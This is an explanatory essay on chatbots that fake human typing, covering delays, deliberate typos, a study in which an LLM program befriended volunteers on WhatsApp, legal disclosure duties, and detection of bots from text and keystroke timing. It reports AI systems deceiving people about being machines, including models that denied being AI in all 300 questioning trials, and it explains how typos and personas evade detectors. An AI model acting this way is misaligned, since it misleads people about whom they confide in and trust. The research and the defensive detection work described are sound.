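In text chats, the most common counterpart of "um" is probably a delay with a typing indicator, the moving dots that show someone is writing. Facebook's Messenger lets a business's chatbot show the same dots as a friend who is typing. In *Faster Is Not Always Better* (2018), Ulrich Gnewuch and colleagues note that many chatbots delay their replies to imitate human typing time. Their customer-service experiment compared a chatbot that replied almost instantly with one whose delays depended on the complexity of the messages. People found the delayed chatbot more human and were more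 satisfied.

In a second experiment, published in 2022, Gnewuch and colleagues found that delays made a chatbot more appealing to people who had never used one and less appealing to people who had. The benefit may not last, because there must be far fewer people now who have never used a chatbot.

Deliberate typos are much less well documented. The clearest examples come from contest entries and research chatbots such as Angela and Laura. No one seems to have counted how many companies program typos into their chatbots, and an outsider would find that hard to do. A typo in a support chat could come from a human agent, a persona prompt, a careless scriptwriter or a deliberate script, and a customer couldn't tell which without seeing the company's own files.

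The practice may be rare in customer service. In a pilot survey by Bluvstein and colleagues, people who imagined being managers were wary of typos. If real managers are too, few would approve a script that includes them. But this is a guess about motives, and it applies less to companies that sell companionship, where seeming human is a large part of the product.

Companies can sell much more by hiding that an agent is a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Calls from an undisclosed voice chatbot produced as many purchases as calls from skilled employees, and four times as many as calls from inexperienced ones. When the same chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

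This real deployment measured how disclosure affected sales. It didn't test slips, so it doesn't show that a fake hesitation sold anything. A few typos probably wouldn't recover the sales lost after disclosure, because in Bluvstein and colleagues' experiment, a corrected typo made a chatbot that people knew was a chatbot seem somewhat more human but no warmer.

### A false friend on WhatsApp

The most detailed account of typos used on people who did not know they might be talking to a machine comes from fraud research. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks becoming someone's friend or partner by text message, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested whether a language model could build the friendship in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025).

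Researchers told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they were taking part in a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week. One partner was a trained member of the university's staff or community, and the other was a program built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before sending a reply, the program split long texts into short messages, relaxed the punctuation, added small typos and simulated typing delays. It also waited a random time, often minutes, went offline at night and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet.

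The volunteers trusted the program significantly more than the human partner (p = 0.007). On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% installed it for the program and 18% for the human, or roughly ten people and four people.

These results are alarming, but they provide little evidence about the effect of typos, because every version of the program made them. The volunteers praised its attentiveness instead. One called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". The program also had advantages unrelated to style, since it could answer at any time, while the human partners chatted as part of their working day, after six hours of training. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some of the gap in installations could reflect which app people wanted.

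When volunteers became suspicious, it was usually because the program knew so much, and a plausible excuse was enough to reassure them. One volunteer asked whether the partner was using AI to answer and believed the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects. When the program forgot someone's name, it could apologise for being forgetful. A typo might have made these excuses more believable, but the volunteers' comments don't show that it did.

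Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew something all along. Hindsight bias can explain why people reinterpreted odd moments as warning signs, but not why so many picked the right partner, since only about 11 would have done so by guessing. The program must have left real clues despite its typos and delays, and the volunteers missed them because nobody had given them a reason to look. Jones and Bergen's interrogators, by contrast, were looking for clues from the first message.

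An ethics board approved the experiment, and the researchers debriefed everyone and recorded no distress. One volunteer, though, said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

### What scammers do with language models

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims forced to send the messages. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. The workers pasted in rough drafts for it to polish, translated messages into languages they didn't speak, or had it draft replies from the chat history.

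Most of this improves the writing rather than adding typos. Polished messages suit scammers, who often pretend to be wealthy professionals, and fake typos are less necessary while a human worker still sends the messages and can make real mistakes. They would be more useful to a gang that had replaced its workers with software. The interviewees described small trials of automation but no scam run entirely by a model, mainly because forced labour was still cheaper. AI use in real romance fraud is therefore well documented, but the use of imitated typos in it is only suspected.

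### Machines that answer surveys

Researchers who pay people to fill in online surveys have a similar worry. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College showed that an AI agent could complete surveys like a human respondent and evade detection. Westwood built the agent for research, so its success doesn't show that this kind of fraud is common.

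Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two later papers overstate the danger by conflating separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and they released it themselves. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a newer analysis that found no sign so far of chatbots getting into survey data in this way. An outside researcher, Natalia Pinzón, called the analysis rigorous but said coordinated fraud by people was part of a broader problem.

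These two replies aren't independent of each other or of the industry. Andrew Gordon, who co-wrote both, works for Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, and each reply has another co-author who used to advise the company. Prolific would lose business if researchers stopped trusting its participants. A replication by someone else would therefore be useful, although this conflict of interest doesn't suggest that the findings are wrong.

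Earlier suspicions about bots in surveys were partly mistaken, and one reason was that bad English made some human respondents look like bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes answers that seemed to come from bots but came from people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

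### Comfort against deception

Delays and typing dots are fairly easy to defend. An instant block of text can feel abrupt, and the dots show that an answer is coming, even to a user who knows that nobody is typing. A typo gives the user no such information, so if it helps at all, it helps by making the agent seem more human.

Designers can reply that people may enjoy a more human style. Someone who uses a companion app every evening might prefer a character who fumbles a word now and then, much as phone users don't mind that the camera's click is a recording. As long as the user knows what the character is, the typo is part of a performance. Users may also talk more to such a character. The volunteers in the WhatsApp study sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the program, and several clearly liked talking to it. Whether that is a benefit depends on the company's aims, because the same engagement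 made people more willing to install an app when a stranger asked them to.

The objection is strongest when the user doesn't know. People decide what to confide and whom to help partly on the basis of who is asking, and a fake typo is meant to influence that judgement. A restaurant worker might patiently repeat the opening hours for a nervous caller but hang up on a machine. The objection is weaker for a disclosed bot but still applies, because a notice at the top of a chat is easy to miss or forget, while the typos continue throughout. Users who remember that the agent is a bot may take a typo for poor workmanship, as Laura's users did, and those who forget may be misled, so the typo seems unlikely to help the customer in either case.

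Bots that imitate human slips also harm people outside the conversation. A real employee can no longer reassure a doubtful customer by writing naturally, and a friend with a new phone number may have to prove who they are. Nobody seems to have measured this loss of trust. Researchers could tell half of the participants in an experiment that the clumsy typist they had just chatted with was a bot, then introduce everyone to a real person and see whether the first group trusted that person less.

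### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Laws in the European Union and California concern whether people find out that they are dealing with a machine. Neither jurisdiction bans fake typos as such, so a typo matters only when it helps keep people from finding out.

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide interactive AI systems to design them so that people are told they are interacting with an AI, at the latest when the interaction starts. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines for breaking it can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is whichever is lower.

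In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act, which led to some confusion about dates. The amendment gave older systems extra time, until 2 December 2026, to comply with Article 50(2), a separate rule about machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. It did not delay the duty to tell people they are talking to AI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They don't discuss typos, but several passages are relevant to them.

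In most cases, the Commission thinks that one prominent notice before the first interaction is enough. A company could therefore display "You are chatting with an AI system" and then let its chatbot send "helo" and "*help". The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, or whenever the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be misled or confused about this. If a customer who missed the notice replies to the correction with "haha, I can never type before my coffee either", the chatbot should explain that it is an AI, because the reply suggests that the customer thinks it is human.

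The Commission also expects periodic reminders for companion chatbots and for subjects such as health and financial advice. A human name or face doesn't count as disclosure, and neither does a vague word like "assistant".

A company may skip the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably observant person that the agent is an AI. The Commission wants this exception limited to cases with almost no doubt, and it lists writing patterns among the factors to consider. A company whose chatbot imitates human typing would have trouble arguing that no customer could mistake the chatbot for a person.

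Article 50 leaves a gap for simple software, because it covers only AI systems and the Commission excludes basic automatic replies that follow fixed rules. Maya's scripted greeting might therefore not be covered, although the same greeting from a language model would be. Whether a keyword-matching chatbot like Angela counts as AI under the Act would depend on how it was built. EU consumer law still prohibits misleading customers about the main characteristics of a service, whatever software the company uses.

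Two exemptions allow an AI system to be presented as human. Researchers may hide a system's identity if it exists only for research, and the Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell AI from humans in conversation. Police may use an AI undercover agent where a law authorises it.

Whether chatbots meet the duty to answer honestly will depend on how companies set them up, because language models haven't reliably disclosed that they are AI on their own. Gressel and colleagues asked three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic whether they were AI, putting the question to each model 20 times in each of five wordings. The models had instructions to stay in a human character, and they denied being AI or avoided the question all 300 times. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

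### California's bot law

California's law is older and narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as reproduced by Public.Law, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the intent is also to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote.

That second intention is a demanding requirement. If Maya poses as a woman in a call centre but describes the phone contract accurately, the company has deceived the customer about Maya, but arguably about nothing else. The law also covers only websites and apps, including social networks, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, so a phone call like Duplex's probably isn't "online" in the law's sense.

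Anyone who discloses a bot clearly and conspicuously isn't liable under this law, even if the bot fakes typos, because the law has no further rule about how a bot may write. Legislators tried to revise the law with AB 410, a bill on bot disclosure. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the bill passed the Assembly 77 to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August.

### Newer laws on companion chatbots

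California's separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243, came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* quotes the law's definition of a companion chatbot, which includes humanlike responses, "anthropomorphic features" and the ability to keep up a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not apply to Maya.

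*New California law requires AI to tell you it's AI* explains that SB 243 requires a company to give clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking its companion chatbot is human. Unlike the older law, SB 243 doesn't require intent to deceive. Fake typos could help trigger the duty by making a reasonable person more likely to be misled, but the chatbot can keep making them after the company gives notice. The company must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine.

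New York's companion law, also from 2025, requires disclosure whether or not anyone would be misled. The company must tell every user at the start of a conversation that the companion isn't human, and repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. This is simpler to enforce because nobody has to argue about how human the typing looked. But an adult who chats for two hours may see only the first notice, however many typos the companion makes and corrects after that.

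## Telling machines from people by what they write

A notice that a chatbot is an AI helps only the people who see it, and a fraudster's bot won't carry one. Everyone else has to judge from the messages, and people who try do a little better than chance. Some researchers found software worse than people at spotting machines, and others found it much better. Differences in the programs' prior training and in the decisions they had to make explain most of this disagreement.

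### People reading other people's conversations

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 participants label 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. About 59% of the labels were right. Factual and structured formats were easier to label than complex ones, and practice made almost no difference. Participants tended to attribute monotony and a lack of coherence to machines, but the reasons they ticked had little relation to whether their labels were right. Two automated tools scored 88% on the same collection.

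In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) studied conversations rather than finished texts. They gave transcripts of five-minute imitation tests to GPT-4o and to 50 people from the same population as the students who had conducted the tests.

| Judge | Humans recognised | Machines recognised | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 71% | 60% | 64% |
| People reading transcripts | 73% | 53% | 60% |
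| GPT-4o reading transcripts | 92% | 25% | 49% |

One of the machine witnesses had a prompt to write informally and make spelling and grammar errors. People reading the transcripts judged it human 84% of the time, significantly more often than they judged the real students human. They judged the same model human 64% of the time when it had a sarcastic persona and only 30% when it was simply told to seem human, though the prompts differed in much more than spelling. A machine can therefore pass as human to people who only read the chat as well as to the person in it. This matters on social media, where many more people read an exchange than take part in it.

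The judges' confidence did not indicate whether they were right. One was completely sure that this witness was human because it used "texting language" such as "hbu". Another was equally sure that a real student was a machine, partly because the student brought chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party.

*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) compared human interrogators with GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the same role. It found that people made only modest use of the linguistic features that mattered, but were comparatively good at reporting which features had guided them.

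### Whether it helps to ask the questions

An interrogator can follow up on a suspicious answer and notice how long it took to arrive, but a reader can't do either. Even so, the live interrogators beat the readers by only four percentage points, which could be due to chance. *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues) had earlier found a gap of about 16 points, but its interrogators and readers came from different populations, so the later comparison is better.

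The readers also had help, because the transcript included the witness's answers to someone who was trying to expose a machine. A person scrolling through an ordinary thread of replies has no answers of that kind.

A much larger project by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues appears to show that people identify machines far better when they can question them. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports 72,191 tests across six tasks, three of them involving language. People who read finished conversations recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones. When people questioned a human and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a phone app, they were right every time.

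Antipov (2026), in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, a Russian news report on the project, notes that only ten of these live conversations took place. There were also signs that the chatbot was a machine: it sometimes refused a question on the grounds that it was an AI program, and its replies still differed from a person's in length and timing. When the researchers switched to Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled, 28 new participants no longer got everything right, although they did better in longer exchanges.

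Questioning can help people tell machines from humans, but most gain little from it. Rathi and colleagues suggest that interrogators may not know which questions to ask. This fits the live tests, where few people tried the most effective tactics.

### Why language models often miss each other

GPT-4o was right 49% of the time, about what a coin toss would score, and Rathi and colleagues found it significantly worse than either group of people. That figure slightly understates its ability, because 395 of the 616 games had a machine witness and GPT-4o called 81% of the witnesses human. A judge who called every witness a machine would have scored 64%, the same as the live interrogators. When humans and machines count equally, GPT-4o is still the worst judge, but by a smaller margin, averaging 58.5% compared with 63% for the people who read the transcripts.

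GPT-4o was also the judge most easily swayed by a casual style. It judged the witness with the spelling errors to be human 95% of the time. It was much more likely than people to cite perfect grammar as a reason to suspect a machine and an informal tone as a reason to trust a witness.

In October 2026, the press reported an even worse result for AI judges from the study *When machines judge humanness*, in which seven language models each asked a hidden partner up to ten questions. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported that the models caught just three AI participants in 98 tests. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, gave the figure as three in 238 tests.

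The larger number includes the tests with human partners, in which there was no AI to detect. The figures fit a design in which each of the seven models questioned all seven models under two different prompts (98 tests) and each of the 20 human volunteers once (140 tests). The volunteers were members of the research group.

One of the two prompts told the AI partner only to hide its identity and sound human. The other also asked for a consistent personality, short and varied answers, and occasional small language mistakes. Müller reports detection rates of 6.1% and zero, which would be three out of 49 and none out of 49. That difference could easily be luck, and the mistakes could have made almost no difference when the judges were already failing to detect nearly every AI partner.

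On average, the judges gave AI partners an 88% probability of being human and real people only 78%, so a general tendency to say "human" doesn't fully explain this failure. Their most common reasons were that a personality seemed authentic or that emotions seemed true. Language models write fluently about both, as the live tests with human interrogators had already suggested.

The AI examiners in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* also did worse than its 17 human participants, and tended to label machines as human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogue, nine models averaged 45% and people averaged 73%.

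### Newer judges and an easier decision

The seven judges in the October reports were early-2025 models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More recent models have done far better, on a task that suits them. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party games. The judge had to say which witness in each pair was human, so a tendency to judge everyone human couldn't distort the result.

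Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 78% of pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%. The interrogators who had held the conversations scored 55%. The format alone doesn't explain the models' success, since the older GPT-4 scored 48% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 40% on the same pairs. But the best judges were released after the witnesses they judged, and Hager and colleagues warn that these models may have seen text from those witnesses in training. They may not do as well against a chatbot of their own generation.

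They also had trouble with the introverted, slangy persona that had helped GPT-4.5 and Llama beat real people:

| Judge | Correct when the machine had no persona | Correct when it had one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Live interrogators | 69% | 40% |

Casual writing can therefore mislead a capable AI judge as well as a person, even without deliberate typos.

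### How a simple program can beat people

Zhang and colleagues found that even simple AI judges outperformed humans, but those judges were a different kind of program, mainly support vector machines. The researchers had a language model convert each text into a list of numbers that partly captures its meaning and style. The support vector machine then learned from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between human and machine texts, and labelled new texts by which side they fell on.

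| Judge of conversations | Humans recognised | Machines recognised |
|---|---|---|
| People reading the conversation | 66% | 47% |
| Support vector machine, reading one sentence | 65% | 67% |
| ChatGPT, after seeing one labelled conversation | 59% | 56% |

Without the labelled example, ChatGPT judged conversations poorly, as GPT-4o did. The two studies conflict much less than their headlines suggest, because in both a language model is a weak judge without training for the task. A classifier trained on many labelled answers from the chatbots it will face does better.

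Much of the classifiers' advantage over people comes from familiarity with the chatbots they were trained on. When Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers on chatbots left out of the training, the classifiers did slightly worse than people at judging conversations. They also retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as some human judges had received with feedback. The retrained classifiers did about as well as people on conversations and worse on image captions. Someone trying to unmask a stranger's bot rarely knows which model is behind it, so the results for unfamiliar chatbots are probably more realistic.

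Detection rates also varied by task. On captions, the fully trained classifier recognised 83% of the machine answers, compared with 46% for people. On word associations, where each answer was a single word, the figures were 91% and 47%, according to a summary by Harvard. Some of that success is artificial, because the average includes cases where the classifier used the numerical word representations of the same model that had produced the answers, which made detection nearly perfect.

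People judged conversations between Meta's chatbot BlenderBot and another AI to be human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did conversations between real people. Yet BlenderBot was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect, evidently because of regularities in its sentences.

### What text classifiers measure

One widely used signal is how predictable the words are. A language model can give a probability for each word in a text, based on the words before it. A detector can then calculate the average surprise:

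average surprise = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the first and second words, and n is the number of words. After "See you", the word "tomorrow" might have a probability of 0.2, which gives a surprise of 1.6, while "Thursdayish" might have a probability of 0.0001 and a surprise of 9.2. Language models tend to produce likely words, so a low average surprise suggests that a machine wrote the text. DetectGPT, an open-source variation on this method, rewords a passage slightly without changing the meaning and measures how far the probability drops. The drop tends to be larger for machine text, because the model's original wording was already a likely one.

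Trained classifiers can also learn sentence patterns and tone. Zhang and colleagues checked punctuation, word length, sentence length, parts of speech and other simple features, and none reliably separated people from machines across their tasks. Tone may be more useful. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Nicolò Pagan, Petter Törnberg and colleagues had language models write replies to social media posts. Classifiers told these from human replies with 70% to 80% accuracy, and emotional tone was among the differences that remained after the researchers tried to make the models sound more human.

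Detectors that average the surprise of words are less accurate on short chat messages because they have fewer words to average. Suppose, with invented figures, that human words average 0.5 higher in surprise than machine words, and that the surprise of single words has a standard deviation of 2.5 in both groups. If the words varied independently, a detector with its cut-off halfway between the averages would be right 59% of the time after five words, 76% after 50 and 98% after 400. The persona in Jones and Bergen's games was instructed to keep most replies under five words, so eight replies would total about 40 words. Short messages also make it harder for people to identify a machine by message length. In the Turing Hotel experiment, AI messages were on average more than three times as long as human ones, but the brief ones often resembled human messages.

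Surprisingly, GPTZero, a commercial detector, did best on Hager and colleagues' benchmark. It picked the human in 89% of pairs when given only the witnesses' messages, and the persona prompt hardly affected its accuracy. DetectGPT scored 46%, no better than guessing, though it had to rely on a very small language model from 2022. Hager and colleagues classify both tools as detectors based on word probabilities. But they also describe GPTZero as trained on the output of popular language models, so predictability alone may not explain its success.

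The 89% also depends on having a pair to compare. When GPTZero had to label each conversation separately, as it would for a customer in a support chat, its accuracy was 77%. Some loss is inevitable, because labelling single conversations requires one cut-off that suits every writer, whereas labelling a pair only requires checking which score is higher. If the scores of humans and machines followed bell curves of equal width, 77% on single conversations would correspond to about 86% on pairs.

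GPTZero did worst against ELIZA, the pattern-matching program from the 1960s, choosing correctly in only 59% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on those pairs. ELIZA's replies are obviously mechanical, but a person wrote the templates. The same would be true of Maya's script. A detector could correctly conclude that no language model had written Maya's greeting and still leave the customer thinking that a person was typing. The opposite error is also possible, since the scam workers who had ChatGPT polish their drafts were human.

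Liam Dugan and colleagues found in the detector benchmark *RAID* (2024) that adding misspellings to machine-written text made it somewhat harder to detect, though how much harder depended on the detector.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of bots and has a false positive rate of 5%. Most people would probably trust its verdict. But as with a corrected typo, how much the verdict proves depends on how many bots there are:

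| Out of 10,000 chats | If 10% are bots | If 1% are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Humans flagged | 450 of 9,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 15% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but the second has so many humans that the 5% wrongly flagged outnumber all the bots. When 1% of chats are bots, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for nine in ten flags to be correct.

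People relying on intuition do worse. In a study by Rathi and colleagues, people who read transcripts identified 53% of the machines and mistook 27% of the humans for machines. If one in ten chat partners were a bot, a reader with those rates would be right only 18% of the time when calling a partner a bot.

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still flag people wrongly in use. Retraction Watch reports that a detector from Prolific caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Zero false flags in 124 surveys is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2.4%. If the rate were that high and 1% of respondents were bots, about seven in ten flags would be wrong.

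But the tool also flagged around 16% of 400 responses from one company, or roughly 64. A false positive rate of 2.4% would account for at most ten of those, so most of the flags were probably right if the tool works as well on that company's respondents as it did on the test group.

A flag that is right 15% of the time can still be useful when only 1% of chats involve a bot, because a flagged chat is then 15 times as likely as average to involve one. That is enough reason to ask another question, but not to close someone's account.

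### Who gets flagged by mistake

False positives are more common for some groups of writers than for others. The best-known evidence is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they mislabelled few essays by American eighth-graders. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more familiar phrases, which makes their words more predictable, and most of the detectors measured predictability.

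When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the second-language essays, the false positive rate fell from 61% to about 12%. The detectors were more likely to flag people who had written every word themselves than people whose essays a chatbot had touched up. Detectors have changed since 2023, and essays aren't chats, so the 61% is a poor guide to how any current product performs. The same cause could easily produce false positives in chat, though, where cautious writers rely on stock phrases and messages are short.

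Human judges often suspect writers who are too formal or whose grammar is too good, so they can mistake careful typists for machines. Researchers have also mistaken survey respondents for bots because of their poor English. Software can therefore suspect second-language writers for writing simply, while human readers can suspect them for writing stiffly or making mistakes.

An average false positive rate can hide such differences between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 41% of a group that makes up a tenth of users, and 1% of everyone else. Its overall rate is 5%, as in the table above. Among 9,000 people, it would wrongly flag 450, and 369 of them would belong to that group.

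Running the detector again on a person's next chat wouldn't solve the problem, because people keep their vocabulary and habits from one chat to the next, so the detector is likely to repeat its mistake. If mistakes were independent, a 5% error rate would wrongly flag the same person twice in only one case in 400. An employer or website that sees two flags may feel more certain, even though the second flag shows only that the person writes consistently.

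## Telling machines from people by how they type

A program can imitate a person's slang and typos but still send messages at suspiciously regular intervals or fill a text box faster than anyone could type. Detectors that check timing ignore word choice, so they shouldn't penalise people for writing simply in a second language. But they require precise timing data. Anyone in a chat can see when messages arrive, but usually only the owner of the website or app can record individual key presses.

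### Regular bots in Yahoo! chat rooms

In 2007, spam bots were so common in Yahoo!'s public chat rooms that they sometimes outnumbered the people. For *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (2008), Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues logged 1,440 hours of conversation in 21 rooms and spent about 100 hours labelling the users by hand. They found 14 kinds of bot, and 16 in a longer paper, *Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (2011).

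Their main detector used only two facts about each user: the delays between messages and the length of each message. People were irregular in both, while many bots ran on timers. The researchers measured irregularity as entropy, which is higher when a value is harder to predict:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Here p₁ is the share of delays that have the first length, p₂ the share that have the second, and so on. Some of the bots chose their delays from 40, 64 and 88 seconds. If each came up a third of the time, the entropy would be about 1.6 bits, while 16 equally common delays would give 4 bits. The researchers also used a version that accounts for order. Delays that alternate between 10 and 60 seconds have some entropy on the first measure but none on the second, because each delay determines the next.

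Given samples of 100 messages, the detector caught all 419 bot samples and wrongly flagged 17 of 1,713 human ones, or about 1%. If only 1% of users were bots, though, about half of the flags would still be wrong.

The cleverest bots looked human in either their timing or their message lengths, but not both. Responder bots answered when a person wrote something, such as a question, so their timing resembled that of the people around them, and the two delay tests caught only 3% and 13% of their samples. But they built their messages from templates, and the order-sensitive test of message length caught every sample. Replay bots repeated sentences that people had written elsewhere, so the length tests caught none of them. But they sent those sentences on a timer, and the delay tests caught them all.

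The researchers also tried a text classifier, which needed only 25 messages. After training on the August bots, it caught 27% of the regular timer bots in the November logs and 3% of the replay bots, which were new. The timing detector did not have this problem with new bots because it was trained only on data from people.

A modern chatbot is more like the responder bots, since it also writes in reply to messages. Conversations are also usually too short for this method. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute imitation tests had a median of 22 messages, so a detector that needs 100 would not have enough data by the end of a typical chat.

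### The gap between two key presses

Keystroke dynamics, the timing of key presses, pauses and deletions, provides far more data. A 30-character reply is only one message, but typing it leaves 29 gaps between key presses. If tᵢ is the moment when the typist presses key number i, then:

gapᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ

Suppose two visitors to a website each type a five-letter word, and the site records the four gaps in milliseconds (ms):

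| | Gaps | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visitor | 120, 120, 121, 119 | 120 | 0.7 | 0.6% |
| Second visitor | 95, 180, 310, 135 | 180 | 81 | 45% |

The first visitor is almost certainly a program, because people can't time their keystrokes to the millisecond and some pairs of letters are harder to type than others. The second visitor's 310 ms gap could come from an awkward reach between keys or hesitation over the spelling.

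Real programs can be even easier to spot. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) studied seven AI browsing agents, language models that operate a web browser for a user. The agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts on a test website. Three agents pasted their text. The other four could type, although Claude for Chrome typed only when told to.

| Who was typing | Average time a key was held down | Average time until the next key | Total per character |
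|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 97 ms | 120 ms | 218 ms |
| Manus | 53 ms | 1.4 ms | 54 ms |
| Skyvern | 11 ms | 9.5 ms | 21 ms |
| Browser Use | 10 ms | 5.3 ms | 16 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | 0.9 ms | 0.6 ms | 1.5 ms |

Wang and colleagues evidently measured the time from releasing one key to pressing the next, so only the last column is comparable to the gaps in the worked example. The students typed about 55 words a minute, and Claude typed about 8,000.

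A detector should consider speed as well as relative variation. Claude's pauses between keys averaged under a thousandth of a second, too fast for a person, even though their relative variation looked fairly human, with a standard deviation equal to 30% of the mean. The students' pauses had a standard deviation of 79 ms. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) gives about 55 ms for human typing, so a suitable cut-off probably depends on who is typing and what they are writing.

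Wang and colleagues' classifier used typing, scrolling and mouse movements together to tell the agents from the students and from each other. Its score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task, when it was tested on a task it hadn't seen in training. Some of those errors may have been confusions between two agents, which wouldn't matter for a website that only needs to tell humans from machines.

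### What deletions add

The share of key presses that were deletions contributed nothing to Wang and colleagues' best classifier. The students pressed backspace or delete about as often as two of the agents, Manus (7% of key presses) and Skyvern (2%).

Deletion patterns are more revealing. Manus pressed delete before it had typed anything, apparently to clear the box. Skyvern repeatedly typed a complete answer, deleted it all and typed another with the same meaning. A person who writes "helo" is more likely to go back one letter and carry on. A detector with a keystroke record could also check whether the writer repaired a mistake within a second, as Conijn and colleagues described.

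A customer who receives "helo" and then "*help" sees only two finished messages and their arrival times, so can't tell whether anyone typed them. Even a simulation that displays typing, like Zhou and Hu's, doesn't use a keyboard.

The company that runs a chat can record what visitors type into its text box, so keystroke dynamics can help a phone company detect a customer's bot. A customer who wants to know whether the company's agent is a bot can't use this method. Someone talking to a stranger on a messaging app would have to rely on the app's owner to check, and a bot that sends messages through a direct software connection to the service may produce no key presses.

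### Typing checks in surveys and CAPTCHAs

Researchers who run online surveys control the page, so they can record typing if participants agree. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) recommends this as one defence against AI survey respondents and supplies code for it. The code records the time between key presses, how long the participant holds each key and how often the participant uses backspace. It also records mouse movements, switches to another window and attempts to copy or paste. A simple check is to compare the number of key presses with the length of the answer, since nobody types 400 characters with ten key presses.

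In one pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some may have been using a chatbot, but others may have drafted their answer in another program. In the main study, the researchers blocked pasting, and 4.7% tried it anyway. Several participants who had passed the checks gave identical nonsensical answers. The researchers present these figures as an illustration and don't report how accurately the typing records identify AI.

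A CAPTCHA is a test meant to let people into a website and keep bots out, such as picking out the photos that contain a bus. *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (Aghaei Nia, 2025) describes one that also checks how the visitor types. A language model writes an easy question, such as the color of a clear sky, and the visitor types the answer. The visitor passes if the answer is right, nothing has been pasted, and the gaps between key presses have a standard deviation above 20 ms. Answers of more than three characters must also take longer than 150 ms to type. In the worked example, the second visitor would pass and the first would fail.

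Fifteen volunteers attempted three questions each. They passed 87% of the time on the first try and always by the second. Typos caused most of the failures. The system blocked two simple scripts in all 100 attempts. One pasted its answers, and the other pressed a key exactly every 50 ms.

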